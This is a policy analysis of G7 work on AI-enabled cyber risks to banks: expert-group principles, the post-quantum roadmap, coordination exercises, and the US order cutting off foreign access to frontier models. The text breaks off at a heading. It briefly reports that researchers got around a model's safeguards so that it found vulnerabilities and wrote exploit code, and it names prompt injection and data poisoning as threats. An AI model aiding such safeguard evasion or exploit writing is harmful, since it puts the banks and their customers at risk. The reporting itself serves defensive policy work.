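The group mainly produces short papers of principles, most of them in a series titled "Fundamental Elements". The first came out in October 2016, a few months after thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in an attack involving SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment instructions. Sarah Bloom Raskin, then the group's American co-chair, said that such threats had not destabilised the financial sector but could do so (reported in East & Partners' *G7 focus on financial cyber security*). The IMF reached much the same assessment eight years later.

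That first paper was two pages long and addressed boards and senior managers. Its eight elements were strategy, governance, risk assessment, monitoring, response, recovery, information sharing and continuous learning, according to AMU Edge's *G7 agrees to cybersecurity standards for financial sector*. Later papers each covered a single subject in more detail. Regulation Tomorrow's *HM Treasury publishes collection of Fundamental Elements documents* (2023) lists papers on ransomware (2022), outside suppliers (2018 and 2022) and penetration testing (2018), in which hired hackers imitate real attackers. *G-7 Fundamental Elements of Cyber Exercise Programmes* (2020) recommends that authorities and firms regularly rehearse their response to an attack.

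The most recent paper in the series, the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response and Recovery* (2025), covers how authorities, banks and suppliers can handle a serious attack together. The group calls the paper's ten elements "non-binding, high-level principles" and says they are not regulatory expectations. Supervisors can choose whether to write them into national rules.

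Seven countries with different laws can agree on principles much faster than on rules, and a bank that operates in all seven benefits if its supervisors at least ask about the same things. The disadvantage of principles is that almost any bank or authority can claim to follow them. For example, the group recommends agreeing in advance on the thresholds that would trigger a joint response, but it doesn't propose any, so each arrangement has to set its own. A usable threshold might be that large banks in two countries have been unable to make payments for two hours.

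The group also publishes papers outside the series. *Reconnection Framework Best Practice*, from 2025, deals with reconnecting a firm's systems after a cyber incident. The Paris instruction to identify best practices will probably lead to a similar document. A paper on frontier AI could describe how well-run banks test an emergency patch within a day, which would help banks that still take a month.

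### The other G7 cyber group

The G7 also has a Cybersecurity Working Group, which is easy to confuse with the expert group because both have issued papers on AI and on quantum computers.

| | Cyber Expert Group | Cybersecurity Working Group |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2015, under Germany | 2024, under Italy |
| Members | Finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors | Heads of national cyber agencies |
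| Leadership | Bank of England and US Treasury | The country that holds the G7 presidency |
| Scope | The financial sector | Government, critical infrastructure and business in general |

France's cyber agency has led the Working Group since 1 January 2026, according to ANSSI's *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*. In a 2025 statement, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group described its members as the "principals" of their agencies.

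The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group met in Paris on 27 May 2026, nine days after the finance ministers began their meeting there. In its declaration, the group wrote that AI-assisted vulnerability discovery made "smart, efficient patching" of the most critical flaws more important (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). This is closer to the prompt patching Katayama had requested than anything in the finance ministers' communiqué, but it is slightly different advice, because a bank that can't install every patch quickly has to choose which to install first.

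The two groups need each other's knowledge to give such advice to banks. A cyber agency may know that attackers are exploiting a certain program, while a central bank knows which payments would stop if banks switched it off. The expert group's 2025 paper on incidents suggests practical links between such forums, such as sending observers to each other's meetings and using common templates for reports.

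### The 2025 statement on AI

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's (2025) statement on AI and cybersecurity is dated September, and the British government published it on 6 October, six months before Anthropic disclosed Mythos. The five-page text begins with how AI can help defenders detect unusual network activity and fraud, find software flaws and decide which to patch first.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group described how attackers could use AI to write convincing personalised emails, impersonate people with fake audio or video, search software for weaknesses faster, and create malware that changes to avoid detection. Attackers could also target the AI systems that banks use by corrupting the data a model learns from, extracting confidential information, or hiding instructions in text that the model reads (prompt injection). The group also warned that an incident at one widely used AI provider could affect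 many financial institutions.

Financial firms "may consider" seven questions, which in plainer language are:

- Does the way we govern the firm keep up with new AI risks?
- Did we build security into our AI systems from the start?
- Do we know where our data comes from, and have we checked it?
- Do we record and review unusual behaviour?
- Can our systems withstand impersonation and AI-enabled fraud?
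- Do our incident plans cover attacks that use AI and incidents in our own AI?
- How will we get enough people who understand AI?

The suggestions for authorities are even more general. They could build up their own expertise, encourage firms' leaders to take an interest, talk to technology companies and academics, and add AI to their existing risk management. The group wrote that the statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations", so a bank would not break a rule by ignoring the seven questions.

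Mythos made the group's passage on exploits out of date. The group had expected AI to speed up attackers' reconnaissance, which "could lead to increased effectiveness of attacks", and a reader in 2025 would have pictured a hacker using AI to search faster. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities autonomously, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. The group was right about the direction, since elsewhere in the statement it warned that AI could help attackers exploit vulnerabilities faster and more broadly.

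The statement's larger practical gap is that none of its seven questions covers how quickly a bank can install an emergency patch, or how it would cope if no patch existed. Several concern only a bank's own use of AI, so a bank with old software and no AI could have concluded that it had little to do. By July 2026 Canada's banking supervisor was warning the country's largest institutions that advanced models could leave them less time to find and fix vulnerabilities (reported in The News International's *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026)).

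Much of the rest is still useful. Fraudsters don't need a frontier model to imitate a chief executive's voice, and prompt injection becomes more dangerous as banks let AI agents operate their systems. The warning about dependence on one AI provider matters more if many banks start to rely on the same few models for their defence. The group could update the list with a few more questions, such as how many days an emergency patch takes, whether the bank can find every copy of a faulty component, and which systems it could safely switch off.

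### The post-quantum roadmap

Banks encrypt payments and customer data with methods that today's computers can't break in any practical amount of time, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break some of the most widely used ones. Post-quantum cryptography replaces those vulnerable methods with ones that run on ordinary computers and should resist quantum computers. Switching takes years because a large bank uses encryption in thousands of places, many of them inside products from outside suppliers.

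The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) published a roadmap for this switch on 13 January 2026. A task force of financial authorities and industry experts divided the work into six phases, in which a firm makes its leaders aware of the problem, lists where it uses encryption, plans the migration, carries it out, tests the result and keeps monitoring it. The phases can overlap. The group suggested 2035 as an overall target for the financial sector and 2030 to 2032 for the most critical systems. It called the target range "non-authoritative" and said the dates could change with the risk.

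Some data is at risk long before a quantum computer exists, because attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. If a bank has to keep a loan file confidential for 10 years and sends it with the old encryption in 2034, the file is safe only if no attacker has a suitable quantum computer before 2044. A bank that finishes replacing its old encryption on time in 2035 may still have exposed many of its customers' records.

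By September, others had already set earlier targets than the roadmap's. The US government had brought its target forward from 2035 to 2030, and Google was aiming for 2029, according to CyberScoop's *The G7 tells industry to hurry up and prep for post-quantum encryption* (2026). In *Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition* (2026), ANSSI announced that the Working Group of cyber agencies had issued an "urgent call to action" to public and private decision-makers on 3 September.

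On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not in the US post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. The roadmap's dates depend largely on forecasts of when a quantum computer will arrive. US agencies described the new threat as additional to the quantum threat, so 2035 now looks too late as a general target. It is unclear how much earlier banks need to finish, because the companies have not said which methods are affected and see no immediate threat to the public.

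Two unnamed people cited in The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026) said the Bank, which co-chairs the group, had already told lenders on 2 December to move faster. The group now has good reason to revisit its timelines, which it promised in January to do as needed.

The roadmap recommends "cryptographic agility", the ability to replace one encryption method with another without rebuilding the whole system. That advice has held up better than the roadmap's dates. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but a bank that moves to a new method may one day have to replace that one too.

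### The exercise of 18 May

The group also ran a cross-border coordination exercise, which concluded on 18 May 2026, the day the ministers' meeting opened. It simulated a large cyberattack across all G7 jurisdictions, and finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part, according to the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE) Press Release* (2026).

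Such an exercise tests people and procedures more than software. Suppose payments stop at a bank in Milan and another in Toronto on the same morning. Officials would have to find out whether the two failures have the same cause, decide who will contact a supplier that both banks use, and agree on what to tell the public. If Italy announces that everything is under control while Canada closes a market, investors may not trust either government.

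The previous exercise, on 17 April 2024, had a very similar scenario, with an attack on financial infrastructure and firms in every G7 country. It involved 23 financial authorities and some private companies, according to the British government's *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector* (2024). That exercise was mainly meant to strengthen communication and coordination in a crisis. In 2026 the group tested specific improvements suggested by earlier exercises and workshops, which is a sensible use of a repeated scenario. The 2026 press release gives no number of participants and doesn't mention private firms. If private firms were absent, the exercise lost some realism, because in a real attack banks and their suppliers would have most of the technical information.

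Neither announcement includes results, so outsiders can't tell how well the authorities did or which problems remain. The group has good reasons to keep a list of weaknesses secret, but it could publish how many of the improvements from 2024 worked.

The group has also adopted a long-term strategy to hold such exercises more often and more consistently. Twenty-five months passed between the last two, long enough for many officials on a contact list to have changed jobs. The press release doesn't set a new interval. In the release, Francis Brooke, a senior US Treasury official, said the department wanted to deepen practical cooperation through the group as the United States prepared to take over the G7 presidency. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in October the finance ministers approved separate tabletop exercises on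 frontier AI.

### How authorities share information

The US Treasury describes the group as a platform for both policy and information sharing. The group's 2025 paper on collective response gives the best public description of how such sharing can work. Members of an arrangement keep an up-to-date list of contacts and agree when to alert one another. During an incident, they can exchange technical details, coordinate public statements and discuss measures to protect financial stability. They also need a backup way to communicate in case an attack disables their normal phones or email.

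Confidentiality markings show how widely recipients may share information. The paper's examples include the Traffic Light Protocol, which many security teams use. Red information is only for the individuals who receive it. Recipients may share amber information with people in their organisations who need it, and green information with the wider security community. Anyone may publish information marked clear, which is how the group's own AI statement is labelled. For meetings, the paper mentions the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

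In a hypothetical case, attackers enter a Canadian bank through a flaw in a payment program that banks in all seven countries use. Canada's authorities could send an amber warning with the program's name and version, traces of the attack and a temporary way to block it. The other six countries' authorities could alert their own banks the same morning. Nobody abroad would need the Canadian bank's name, its losses or its customers' data, so the warning could leave out these sensitive details.

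Membership also affects what people will share. A larger group is less likely to leave out somebody who needs a warning, but members of a smaller one trust each other more and decide faster. In the paper, the group also recommends separating an authority's supervisory role from its coordinating role. A bank has reason to hesitate before describing its mistakes to an official who could penalise it for them.

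### What blocks a warning

The G7 Cyber Expert Group accepts that legal limits on sharing information differ between jurisdictions. One such limit is supervisors' duty of secrecy. Removing a bank's name from a warning doesn't always hide its identity, because it may be the only bank in the country that runs the affected system. Officials who are unsure whether they may send something will probably ask a lawyer first, and attackers may succeed before the answer arrives.

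Liability discourages firms from reporting early. A bank's own report of a serious flaw could later be used against it in court, the same danger that Ovais Rehman Shah saw in the US Treasury's private warning. And if an authority wrongly blames a software maker's product in a warning, the maker may lose customers and sue. Both risks give firms a reason to wait until they are certain, even though an incomplete warning on the first day might protect more banks.

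Private companies often hold the information that is hardest to obtain. Anthropic and its partners normally report each flaw they find to the software's maintainers. Telling seven governments at the same stage would let central banks prepare, but many more people would then know about flaws that haven't been repaired. The expert group can't compel companies to share information, so it depends on what they volunteer and what national agencies choose to pass on.

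The December announcement is a good example. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticised the secrecy because the government would not say which encryption was affected and the experts who could explain were staying quiet. Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak, and wants the civilian standards agency NIST to speak publicly for the government instead of the National Security Agency.

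Withholding the name of a weak method is defensible, because the name alone could show attackers where to look. But a bank that doesn't know which method is weak can't decide which systems to migrate first, and it may assign its limited staff to the wrong ones. A confidential briefing for central banks and supervisors would be a reasonable compromise, and the expert group already has suitable members and confidentiality markings.

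Governments may still refuse to cooperate. On 3 December Martin Moloney, the FSB's deputy secretary general, said that cyber risks are particularly difficult for global watchdogs because member governments treat them as national security matters and may disagree on what to do (The Jerusalem Post's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*). The G7 has the same problem. The US Treasury co-chairs the expert group, but it can share an American intelligence agency's secrets only if that agency agrees.

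## Who is allowed to use the strongest models for defence?

In April 2026 nearly every organisation with access to Mythos was American. By December security teams could apply for access through a verification programme, but Anthropic decides which teams get it, and the US government showed in June that it can cut off foreign users overnight. At the Evian summit, allies discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might have protected them from such a cutoff, but it apparently never became a formal agreement.

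### What a bank loses without access

A bank that never uses Mythos still benefits from it, because the bank can install patches that Microsoft or Apple write after using the model. But no software maker will search the programs a bank has written for itself, or notice that the bank has connected two sound programs in an unsafe way. Someone with access to the bank's systems has to do that. Central banks have the same problem, since many run payment systems. A supervisor without Mythos also has to rely on other people's accounts of what the model can find.

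However, each extra user adds some risk, because an employee could misuse the model or a criminal could steal a login. Suppose each organisation has an illustrative 0.1% chance per year of a serious case of either, independently of the others. The chance of at least one case in a year is then about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and over 99% with 5,000. Anthropic can close a stolen account, because users reach Mythos over the internet and never receive a copy, but it can't take back an exploit that the thief has already written.

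The trade-off is harder between allies than within one country. If the US government refuses a Japanese bank access to a model, the United States avoids a possible leak, but most of the harm from an unrepaired flaw falls on Japan.

### Who had Mythos in spring 2026

All eleven launch partners that Anthropic named in April are headquartered in the United States. Access went mainly to American companies and government agencies at first, along with several banks, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Britain's AI Security Institute was an exception, but it was testing the model rather than using it for defence.

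On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so with access to Mythos. The new countries included Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, according to an anonymous source in the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. The table shows what is publicly known about four G7 members other than the United States.

| | Requests and plans | What followed |
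|---|---|---|
| Britain | In April, Anthropic aimed to extend access to British banks | The AI Security Institute tested the model in the spring |
| Japan | On 12 May, the three largest banks discussed access with Bessent | Japan was in the June expansion |
| Canada | On 15 April, the finance minister wanted to raise Mythos with other ministers | Canada was in the June expansion |
| European Union | In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for its cyber agency, ENISA, to get access | Anthropic made an offer at the end of May, and ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September |

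The Japanese banks MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho met Bessent in Tokyo the same day Katayama did. The American side signalled it would consider their request for access to Mythos favourably (Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*). A day later, a source expected them to have the model in about two weeks, according to The Star's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026). The banks declined to comment. Japan's inclusion in the June expansion fits that timetable, but doesn't show that all three banks had started using the model.

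The EU had a harder time getting access. In May, Anthropic declined to appear before a committee of the European Parliament, citing short notice, while OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, warned that once the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed", according to the privacy association IAPP. Anthropic told the Commission over the last weekend of May that ENISA could join Glasswing (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)), but an ENISA source told the news service Agence Europe that nothing was confirmed. The two sides were still negotiating terms, including how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see while European staff used its model.

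That is a reasonable worry for banks too. By default, Anthropic keeps what Mythos users send and receive for 30 days to look for misuse. A bank that searches its own code with Mythos may therefore leave a list of its unfixed flaws with a foreign company for a month.

For the financial system, the most useful additions in June may have been shared services. The Financial Times names Swift; Euroclear, which settles securities trades; and Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange. Repairing a flaw at Swift protects thousands of banks without access to Mythos.

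The usual figure of about 200 organisations in early June probably overstates how many were using the model, because each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements and ENISA had not agreed on terms. Australia's intelligence agency ASD welcomed the inclusion of the Australian government and private companies, but Anthropic would not tell the magazine Information Age which Australian organisations were included.

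### What the US government ordered on 12 June

Ten days after the expansion, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter because the department uses it to inform a company that certain exports now need a licence.

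Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, instead wrote that President Trump had signed an executive order banning access. That is almost certainly a mix-up with the executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine new models before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls the June letter an "export control directive", and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent it (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Lutnick's next letter, two weeks later, also refers to a licence requirement.

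The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access to both models too.

Companies that used the models through other products would have had the same difficulty. A German employee might never open Claude but still use a sales program that sends requests to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised firms to trace such hidden connections and check who could use them.

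Some early testers kept the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco confirmed they still had it, while ENISA was shut out. So the order did least harm to some of the firms that already had a head start.

### Why Washington acted, and the case against it

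The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Glasswing's partners. They had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government feared that foreign attackers could do the same.

Anthropic had already argued that other public models could find the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that all eight models the company tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and much smaller model. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But if the results are right, blocking foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep this ability from anyone.

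The jailbreak also can't fully explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and was available only to selected partners. Concern about those partners is a better explanation. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. If that was the main problem, the government could have asked Anthropic to remove the partner without affecting ENISA or the Japanese banks.

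The legal basis was disputed as well. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter, a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Three things about their use here were new:

- The department had previously sought to control a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It had not treated the model itself as controlled technology.
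- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked them.
- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner in the world.

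A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. An export control was an odd tool for the purpose, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The government's defenders could reply that it had to act quickly with the powers it had.

Poireault (2026) reported in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* that, as early as 15 June, security experts urged the government to lift the ban. Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the decision undercut Washington's own campaign to sell American AI abroad.

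### The "trusted partners" idea at Evian

G7 leaders arrived in Evian three days after the shutdown and discussed letting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use advanced American models to strengthen their cyber defences (iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). If Japan qualified as a trusted partner, its government could presumably decide which banks needed the model most. If only companies qualified, each bank would have to apply on its own, and a small one might never be approved.

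Press accounts differ on who proposed the "trusted partner" scheme. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* says representatives of several member countries raised it with Lutnick around a dinner on 15 June. Newsquawk's *The US and Europe have discussed creating a “trusted partner” scheme*, summarising a Financial Times report, instead says Lutnick discussed the proposal with European diplomats. On 17 June President Emmanuel Macron of France led talks on it with the leaders and technology executives, having already discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)). Most likely, the allies proposed the scheme and Lutnick was willing to discuss it, but most of the evidence comes from unnamed diplomats.

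Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued for it at the lunch with AI executives, saying that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and "our financial systems are interconnected". If an attack stops a European bank from paying an American one, it causes problems in New York too.

Stargardter (2026) reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron expected progress on access within weeks. The press reports from Evian describe no entry criteria, list of members or body to run the scheme.

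### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" more narrowly. He wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a licence, and an annex listed more than 100 of them, all American institutions. Foreign employees of these institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model, so a French engineer at an American bank on the list regained access before any bank in France did.

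On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request (Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), so more than one company was now taking this approach.

The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. It had also promised US agencies, but not allied governments, earlier access to important new models, fast warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

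Lifting the controls did not restore everyone's access to Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), Anthropic was still coordinating with Washington over its international Glasswing partners, and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. On 1 July Regnier said that the EU hoped to intensify its talks with Anthropic and meanwhile had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

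ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, a Commission spokesperson said (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). That was five months after Anthropic first disclosed Mythos and more than three months after its offer. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, but the Commission has not said whether they affected ENISA's access. It is also unclear which safeguards were active in the version of Mythos 5 that ENISA received.

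By then Anthropic was widening access in other ways. In August it began offering Mythos 5's security capabilities through other companies' security products, and announced $35 million in usage credits for open-source developers (ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026)). Access through security products may help small banks more than direct access would, since many already pay a security firm but have nobody who could run such a model well.

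Since October, security teams on any paid Claude plan have been able to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In December the newest model, Mythos 5.2, was available to organisations that pass the checks. It costs $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $40 per million tokens it writes, about a third of the April price for Mythos Preview.

There is no sign that governments turned the Evian idea into a standing scheme. Anthropic's programme now serves part of the same purpose, but the company can change its terms and must obey US government orders. Allied finance ministries still have no public guarantee that their banks would keep access to the model if the US issued another order.

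### Wide, narrow or staged access?

Anthropic wants wide access in the long run. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and developers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its main argument is that a bank still waiting for permission when Anthropic's rivals release similar models will start its repairs late. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that wide access can help defenders around the world.

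More users won't lead to more repairs everywhere, though. Open-source maintainers were already struggling to handle the flaws reported by the first 50 partners, and another thousand banks searching the same code would mostly find the same ones. The case for wide access is much stronger for a bank's own programs, because nobody else can search them and the bank's staff would make the repairs.

The case for narrow access is that a few organisations can protect many others. On this view, operating system makers and shared services like Swift should get access first, because adding the 5,000th bank would provide much less protection. Selected defenders also often need a version with fewer safeguards, which is the version a thief would want. For most of the partners it added in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a bank that served everyone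 in Canada would have fewer than half that many customers, and its failure would still be a national crisis.

Louise Marie Hurel argues in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that exclusion also encourages other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. A British industrial group that includes BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments' attitude is to work with American technology where they can and build "around what we can't".

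The obvious compromise is staged access, which widens as safeguards and vetting improve. Anthropic has done roughly this since April, and OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019. Hurel accepts that there are good reasons for tiers, but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and how someone who is refused can appeal. She considers "trusted partner" a political label that doesn't specify what the partner may do with the model.

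She contrasts two ways for governments to get access themselves. The EU's AI Act publicly sets out the AI Office's powers to evaluate models. The American executive order of 2 June lets the government preview a model for 30 days before other partners get it, but the threshold for which models it covers is classified, so allies can't tell in advance which future models Washington will want to see first.

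Of the three, staged access suits the financial system best, as long as the criteria are public and don't depend mainly on nationality. Shared payment and settlement services and the central banks that run payment systems should get access early, followed soon after by large banks with a lot of their own software. Limits on time and purpose would reduce the risk from each user. For example, a bank could use the model for three months to search one payment system, and lose access when the work is done. Anthropic could run most of this scheme alone, but only the US government can promise not to interrupt it.

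Hurel also warns that the argument over the newest models can distract from basic security, such as login controls and protection against phishing. The South Korean inspections in October support this, because a bank can install missing patches and improve its monitoring without Mythos.

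## Did the June summit in Evian produce the concrete measures?

The G7 leaders published no concrete measures against AI cyberattacks on banks. On 17 June they asked the Cyber Expert Group to do almost exactly what the finance ministers had described in May, and they asked the ministers to keep discussing AI. They also brought technology companies into that discussion and encouraged more contact between cybersecurity agencies.

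### The May and June texts compared

The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) is mostly about energy, supply chains and trade imbalances, with one paragraph on what the leaders agreed about frontier AI and finance.

| | Finance ministers, 19 May | Leaders, 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group's tasks | "enhance information sharing and identify best practices", "where appropriate" | "enhance information sharing and identify best practices", "as appropriate" |
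| Mapping of AI's cyber risks | "map cybersecurity risks and opportunities" | Not mentioned |
| Preparedness of the financial system | For cyber risks in general | For quantum technologies only |
| Who discusses AI | Central banks, finance ministries, supervisors and financial institutions | The same, plus "tech companies" |
| Wider economy | "productivity and employment" | "productivity and labour markets" |
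| Cybersecurity agencies | Not mentioned | "further dialogue" with institutions in other G7 groups |
| Deadline for the AI work | None | None |

The leaders' references to supervisors, financial institutions and labour markets were not new. The G7 ministers had already covered all three, though in their separate paragraph on AI in finance rather than in their cyber paragraph.

The inclusion of technology companies is a real addition, since the ministers had left AI developers out in May. But the leaders put the companies in the ministers' general discussion of AI rather than in the expert group's exchange of information, where early warnings about flaws would be most useful.

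The sentence on cybersecurity agencies is also new and could help connect the expert group with the G7's other cyber group. However, the leaders only "encourage" this dialogue, so it isn't mandatory.

The leaders asked for a discussion of AI in finance because frontier models were advancing so quickly, whereas in May the ministers had treated the subject mainly as a question of how banks and other firms adopt the technology. The ministers' cyber paragraph had covered only the G7 members. South Korea, Egypt and Kenya also supported the leaders' statement, but this did not give them a seat in the expert group.

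### Katayama's target

On 18 May Katayama asked for three things by the summit: prompt patching, access to frontier models for like-minded countries, and a united response to attacks. The leaders' paragraph contains none of them. It also doesn't name any models, although Katayama had told reporters that the measures would cover Mythos, OpenAI's forthcoming "Version 6" and a new version of Google's Gemini (Japan's FSA).

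Japan made progress on access, but outside the G7. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June, Katayama said that the Japanese government and some Japanese financial institutions would take part, as Tokyo and the US Treasury had agreed some time before. According to Japan's FSA, the two sides had also coordinated the timing of the announcement. The arrangement offered little protection when the US order against foreign users came ten days later.

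Katayama had also described a looser agreement, under which officials would develop concrete measures "toward" the summit. Outsiders can't rule out that the expert group privately agreed on something, such as a faster way to pass on warnings. Even so, Katayama had expected the talks to become considerably more concrete by the summit, and the public wording on cyber risk showed no such change.

### No separate AI statement and no chair's summary

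The leaders adopted nine documents, none of which is about AI in general. They cover geopolitics, growth, critical minerals, development partnerships, cancer, Ebola, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and children's safety online. The document on children's safety addresses chatbots and AI-generated abuse images but contains nothing a bank could act on. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) confirms that there was no chair's summary, although Canada had issued one in 2025.

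The "joint statement" on AI that some news reports mention is the growth statement. Techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that the leaders would have finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts assess how frontier models could affect financial stability. But the leaders had asked the ministers only to "further discuss" the risks and opportunities, which they can do without reaching the finding that an assessment would normally produce.

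The G7's digital ministers had produced a broader AI text on 29 May. It included support for a tool that helps small businesses judge how ready they are to use AI, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. The tool might help a small lender, though more with adopting AI than with defending itself against attackers.

### The ingredient list for AI systems

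The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the heads of national cyber agencies, came closer to producing measures a bank could use, but its main documents predate the summit. It published guidelines on a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI on 12 May and issued the declaration with the advice on "smart, efficient patching" on 27 May.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. When somebody finds a flaw in one component, a bank can search its SBOMs instead of asking every supplier. Germany's and Italy's cyber agencies negotiated the AI version, which has seven groups of entries covering the list itself, the AI system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure it runs on, its security and its performance (TechInformed's *CISA, G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*).

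Some entries, such as component names, licences and the hashes that identify files, are familiar from ordinary software. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) mentions others that are specific to AI, including a model's lineage (which earlier models it came from), the origin and sensitivity of its data, and protection against prompt injection.

Suppose a bank buys a fraud detection program, and researchers later discover that someone has tampered with an open-weight model used in many such products. With a complete list of the program's components, the bank could check within minutes whether it contains that model. The bank could demand a list in its next contract, and a supervisor could ask whether it has one, but neither has to, because the elements are only recommendations. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*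 (2026) says the document will probably change as AI develops.

The guidelines were not designed to deal with Mythos, though, and are poorly suited to it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) wrote them between August 2025 and February 2026, before Anthropic disclosed the model. They help a bank keep track of the AI it runs, but a model like Mythos can find flaws in any software, including a 20-year-old payment program with no AI in it. For that program the bank needs an ordinary SBOM, which the AI version supplements but does not replace.

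The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also welcomed a Canadian-led statement on post-quantum cryptography, with practical guidance for technical managers in medium-sized and large organisations. According to ANSSI's *A look back at the plenary meeting of the working group*, this was the group's first publication on the subject. In its May declaration, the group planned a second meeting in the autumn to finish the year's work before the United States takes over in 2027.

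### What the lunch with AI executives settled

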